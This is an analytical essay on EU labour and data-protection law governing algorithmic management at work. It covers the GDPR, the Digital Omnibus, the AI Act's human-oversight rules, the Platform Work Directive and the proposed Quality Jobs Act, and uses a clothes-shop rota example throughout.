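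Part of the ETUC's argument is mistaken. It blamed privacy scandals at video-conferencing services during the pandemic on the fact that the "GDPR does not apply to non-European players", but under Article 3(2) the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The EDPS had made the same point about the GDPR's reach three days before the ETUC adopted its resolution. A European employer that uses an American service also remains responsible for its staff's data. A complaint about data transfers to the United States would have been stronger. Two weeks after the resolution, the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that many companies used for such transfers, because US surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately.

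### Enforcement and its limits

The World Employment Confederation-Europe argued in 2020 that existing requirements on human oversight, accountability and explainability were enough for opaque software. The EDPS partly agreed. The White Paper had said that current law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency and human oversight. The EDPS replied that the GDPR already required both wherever personal data was involved. But it said data protection rules mainly protect individuals and may be poorly suited to risks that fall on groups.

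Later evidence suggests that the GDPR has not worked well in the workplace. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a study of ten member states for FES, a German foundation with ties to the Social Democrats, found that workplace data rights were widely underenforced. This supports the employers' view that the EU should enforce the law it has. However, FES also identified a difficulty in the GDPR's design, because it is built around individuals, whereas labour law recognises collective representation. FES recommended obliging every member state to let organisations act without a mandate from each person affected. The GDPR now leaves this optional, so better enforcement would itself require some new law.

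A more basic objection is that an employer can obey the GDPR and still treat workers badly. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a compliant system can impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. For example, a warehouse could tell its staff exactly how it logs their scans, give them copies of the data, have a manager review every warning, and still set a pace that few can keep up for a whole shift. The GDPR may limit how closely the warehouse measures them, but it has no rule on how fast they should work.

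In 2020 the ETUC wrote that the GDPR did not protect workers from stress and intensive schedules, but its proposed remedy was a stronger GDPR. Health and safety law, limits on working time and collective bargaining deal with the pace of work more directly, and the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act might too. Aloisi and De Stefano cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links algorithmic performance monitoring to exhaustion and job strain. This does not show that monitoring causes these problems, since workplaces that were already demanding may also be the most likely to monitor.

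Data protection law has been more useful to workers for obtaining evidence. Turki reports that six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and, in a similar case, the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

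### Proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes that could make such cases harder to win. They are in a part of the Digital Omnibus that is still under negotiation, unlike the amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, an employer could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the worker was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. At present the motive for a request does not matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records without giving a reason, even to prepare a claim against the dentist.

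German employers wanted the change. In *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026), BDA complains of "strategic requests" by employees, often for large volumes of data covering many years, which smaller firms struggle to handle. The burden is real, but workers also put the right to use, as in FES's example of an employee who asks for digital records of working time in a dispute over unpaid hours. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, doubted that a test of motive could work at all, since an employer cannot know what a worker intends and the worker can simply say that the purpose is data protection.

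According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention, not merely on a purpose outside data protection. Intention seems the better test, because someone who wants a record of hours worked to claim the wages for them is not abusing anything. The GDPR also already lets employers refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

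The Commission also proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined the proposals for the European Trade Union Institute by applying them to four past cases. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against the drivers whose accounts it closed. Their conclusion is plausible because the change would remove one of the drivers' arguments, though the drivers could still ask for human review. However, the institute belongs to the ETUC, and nobody can be sure how a court would apply the new wording.

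National governments have already resisted some of the package. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first compromise among them that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But it would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European education unions had urged governments to reject an earlier version of that rule because it would open teachers' data, as well as students', to AI developers (ETUCE, *Students are not for Data Mining*, 2026). The European Parliament expects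 to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only then.

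## What "human in control" means and what say workers should have

The GDPR gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions, but it leaves the choice of reviewer to employers. The phrase "human in control" has the same gap, since the person able to overrule the software may not be someone the workers would choose. The White Paper dealt mainly with whether a human can step in, but the ETUC, like Schömann in her February statement, cared more about who that human would be.

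### Four forms of oversight

The European Commission gave four examples of how people might oversee high-risk AI. A human can approve a result, such as a refusal of social security benefits, before it takes effect. A result such as a rejected credit card application can take effect at once if a human can review it afterwards. A human can watch the system as it runs and stop it, for example with a stop button in a driverless car. Designers can also build in limits, for example by making the car stop when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

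The clothes shops' rota software could have all four. The shop manager reads and approves the draft rota before the staff see it. An assistant who loses a Saturday shift can ask the manager to look again. If the software starts cancelling shifts on a quiet afternoon, the manager can switch it off. The manager can also set it never to change a shift at less than a week's notice.

One person has now supplied every form of oversight on the Commission's list. That person probably also has to meet a wage budget, and can approve a rota that cuts the assistant's hours from 30 to 18. The assistant has no more say than before, even though a human is in control of the software.

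Oversight by a manager is still worth having. A manager may know that someone has to collect a child at five, which isn't in the software's data. But the manager needs time and freedom to use that knowledge. Suppose an area manager approves the weekly rotas for 12 shops with 15 staff each. At one minute per person, this takes three hours, and a minute is long enough to spot a missing shift but not to find out why someone's hours have fallen. If head office also counts how often managers overrule the software, many will stop overruling it.

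### Workers, managers and opting out

In its July resolution, the ETUC wrote that the principle of human control "should apply to workers and managers", but did not say how. It may have meant only that neither group should take orders from software, which would make sense for the area manager. It probably meant more, because in the same resolution it called for workers' representatives to have "a key role in deciding" how employers use workers' data.

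Before the White Paper, the ETUC also wanted workers to be able to opt out of working with or under such systems, though its wording is unclear. The July resolution drops the idea. An opt-out would give control to the person most affected and could suit someone who does not want to work beside a robot, but it works badly for a shared rota. If two assistants opt out, the manager can plan their shifts by hand, but they may get only the shifts left after the software has scheduled everyone else. If half the staff opt out, the software has little left to plan.

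The ETUC makes a stronger claim in the resolution's passage on precaution, where it calls automated decisions that can harm workers "inappropriate to resolve issues relating to both individual and collective labour relations". Taken strictly, this would require a person to decide every dispute over hours, warnings or dismissal, so a right to overrule the software would not be enough. The ETUC did not develop the point or include it in its key messages. The requirement is easier to defend for dismissals, which are rare and serious, than for shifts.

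### The participation the ETUC asked for

The ETUC wanted workers to have control mostly through their representatives. Employers would have to involve these representatives before introducing AI, and the representatives would have a stronger right to "timely and useful" information and consultation. A 2002 EU directive already gave them a right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, but it exempts small employers and leaves the final decision to the employer.

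Before the clothes chain buys the software, staff representatives can ask for a different product, or for a contract that lets them see how the software performs. Once the chain has signed a three-year licence, they can discuss only the settings. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence.

The ETUC also wanted workers to take part in designing and monitoring AI. Monitoring is feasible in any workplace with representatives, but design is harder because a supplier may sell the same rota software to hundreds of employers and will not redesign it for one shop's staff. Workers' role in design would often be limited to helping choose the settings, unless unions dealt with suppliers across a whole industry.

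The ETUC also demanded "free access to the source code" before an AI system is introduced, but did not say for whom. Suppliers would object that the code is a trade secret. A more basic problem is that the code may explain little. If the rota software learned from past sales, its behaviour depends on that data and the chain's targets as well as on the code. Staff would learn more from the wage target, a list of the information that affects who gets which shift, and figures on how part-timers' hours have changed, all of which a union without programmers could use.

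The demand for independent audits is also too broad as written. The resolution says that an independent body must audit "all algorithm-based decisions that have an impact on workers". In a chain of 40 shops, each with 15 staff who work four shifts a week, the rota software makes 2,400 such decisions weekly. The ETUC presumably meant audits of the systems, since it also says that "algorithms should be audited in relation to their purpose". An annual audit could show whether the software treats part-timers worse, which a shop assistant could not discover alone.

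For the ETUC, AI literacy meant that workers should understand what data and AI do in their workplace and be able to question them, as well as know how to operate a system. It also meant that their representatives should have the skills to negotiate about data and AI. Without that training, the other demands would achieve little, because a works council that cannot interpret an audit has to rely on the employer's account of it.

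The ETUC suggested that an independent public authority could monitor AI, with unions "significantly represented" in its decision-making bodies. It preferred extending the mandate of existing EU bodies, such as the Fundamental Rights Agency, over creating a new agency. The EU's agency for safety and health at work might have been a better candidate, as unions, employers and governments already sit on its board. The AI Act later provided for an advisory forum in which the social partners can take part, but the forum cannot make decisions.

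UNI Europa complained in the White Paper consultation that the Commission's plans left out social dialogue. This was slightly overstated, because the Commission wanted the social partners to be among the groups consulted on how the new framework worked. But the Commission proposed no procedure for the workplace itself, where UNI Europa's members would have negotiated.

### The agreement of June 2020

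By then, unions and employers had been negotiating a procedure of their own. The ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited (for small firms) and CEEP (for employers that provide public services) signed the European social partners' agreement on digitalisation (2020). The ETUC's side included a committee representing professional and managerial staff.

Its chapter on AI says that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace". It then lists measures to consider: risk assessments that cover psychological as well as physical safety, freedom from unfair bias, and explanations suited to how serious the consequences are. The chapter does not say which humans should have control. The nearest thing to an individual right is in the next chapter, on surveillance. Its "measures to be considered" include letting affected workers ask for human intervention or contest the decision when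 an employer uses AI for recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal.

The core of the agreement is a cycle of five stages, which the clothes chain could follow like this:

1. Management and staff representatives discuss what the rota software might do and build enough trust to talk openly about it.
2. They map its likely benefits and risks, including the effects on hours, health and skills.
3. They agree on a strategy with goals for the company.
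4. They decide on measures, which might include a trial in two shops, a timetable and a clear division of responsibilities.
5. They review the results together and, if necessary, start again.

Representatives are to have the facilities and information they need to take part. This would be better than learning about the software from a notice in the staff room. But the agreement does not say what happens if the two sides disagree at stage three. It says changes in work organisation should respect both workers' interests and "employers' prerogatives", meaning the employer's right to organise the work. So if the talks fail, the chain can introduce the software anyway, unless national law or a collective agreement prevents it.

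The labour lawyers Iacopo Senatori and David Mangan have criticised the agreement for offering mainly a process. They are largely right. The signatories committed their members to promote and implement it within three years, through each country's own procedures, and did not ask the EU to turn it into law. Still, a process has some value where managers and representatives already trust each other. The agreement also settles a few matters of substance. For instance, employers should normally pay for training they ask a worker to take if it is directly linked to the company's digital changes. Such training would probably teach an assistant how to use the rota software but not how to challenge it.

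#### The case for leaving it to companies

The employers have reasonable grounds for preferring flexible arrangements. A bakery with 12 staff and a car plant with 5,000 need different procedures. If a supplier updates its software every month, a formal consultation on each update would take up everyone's time for little benefit. The agreement, which the ETUC also signed, says that employers and workers "know best the situation on the ground". *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that BusinessEurope has since warned against measures that could undermine social dialogue or harm competitiveness through excessive regulation.

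This argument is weakest on what happens when negotiations fail. If the employer may go ahead anyway, the workers' side has little to offer in return for concessions. Where there is no union or works council, nobody negotiates. Legal rights can give both sides a reason to reach a deal.

German law does this by giving works councils a right of codetermination over the timing of daily working hours and over technology that can monitor staff. The employer needs the council's agreement, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for works councils to call in an expert when they have to assess AI. A German shop with a works council would need its consent to use the rota software. Companies keep some flexibility because each can negotiate its own agreement with its council, but the manager is no longer the only human in control. These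 rules do not help workers in a German shop without a works council.

### What EU law now requires

The AI Act largely follows the White Paper's idea of oversight. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, disregard or reverse their results, and stop them. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a well-trained shop manager would qualify.

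Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not give them a right to be consulted, but existing consultation rights still apply. Employers do not have to comply yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act is potentially more useful to unions. It lets the EU and member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. Employers therefore cannot argue that the Act has already settled the matter for the whole EU. But the article allows better rules without requiring them, and the workers most likely to get them live in countries where unions are already strong.

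The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes much further for people who find work through apps.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems at work | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Employer informs affected workers and their representatives | Platform must also consult its employees' representatives |
| People who oversee the system | Need competence, training and authority | Also have protection from dismissal or discipline for doing so |
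| Decisions only a human may take | None specified for employment | Suspending or closing an account, ending a contract |
| Later checks | Employer monitors how the system operates | Platform evaluates the effects on workers at least every two years, with their representatives |
| Expert help | No rule | Representatives may choose an expert, at the platform's expense if it has over 250 workers in the country |

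A platform may not punish overseers for overruling the software, which deals with the area manager's problem. The decisions reserved for humans reflect a narrower version of the ETUC's claim that software should not resolve matters of labour relations, covering only the cases where the stakes are highest. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties for algorithms as the EU's first. The GDPR already required some explanation of automated decisions to individuals, so the larger change is the role for workers' representatives.

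The directive does not cover the clothes shops, whose staff have ordinary jobs. A courier who delivers the chain's online orders through an app could soon have a better right to challenge an algorithm than the shop assistant who packs them. For now, that right is often theoretical. On 1 December 2026, a day before the deadline for writing the directive into national law, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws it requires. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

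### Whether consultation works

Employers might accept consultation more readily if it did not reduce the gains from new technology. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. This is encouraging evidence against the fear that involving workers must slow a company down. But three firms are very few, and Germany has a long tradition of works councils, so the result may not carry over to countries where staff expect nothing from consultation, or to firms that would never agree to such an experiment. We also cannot tell from it whether stronger rights, such as a veto, would have the same effect.

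There is better evidence that the question now concerns ordinary employers. In a Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Nearly half of the employers surveyed distrusted AI for staffing decisions. The 42% covers every kind of AI use, so the share of companies that let software help decide whom to hire or dismiss could be lower. The survey excluded the largest companies, where such systems may well be more common.

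### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the platform rules to conventional jobs. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for action. The stated aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred, and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first consultation, and the second closed on 28 September 2026.

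The two sides still disagree about whether the EU should legislate. In its reply to the first round, the ETUC (2026) called for binding EU law on algorithmic management, and Pape reports that it wanted this law based on the principle of human control. BusinessEurope (2026) started from the view that quality jobs "are a result of competitiveness". When the second round opened, the ETUC said in a statement carried by industriAll Europe that the Commission had identified the right issues but was not ambitious enough. It added that the non-legislative options the Commission often mentioned would not bring the change workers needed. In December 2025, the European Parliament had already asked for a directive covering human oversight and the information and consultation of workers.

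Aloisi and De Stefano want more than consultation. They argue that collective bargaining should cover both the introduction and the design of these systems, and that employers should be required to suspend harmful ones. They would apply the same minimum rights to all such software, including tools outside the AI Act's definition of AI. For the rota software, these proposals would avoid the argument over whether it counts as high-risk and give staff a say over the wage target as well as the accuracy of the forecasts.

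The social partners could also negotiate an agreement and ask the EU to make it binding, but their talks on a binding agreement about telework and the right to disconnect collapsed in 2023. Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. The deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law came five years after the Commission proposed it, and most governments have just missed it.
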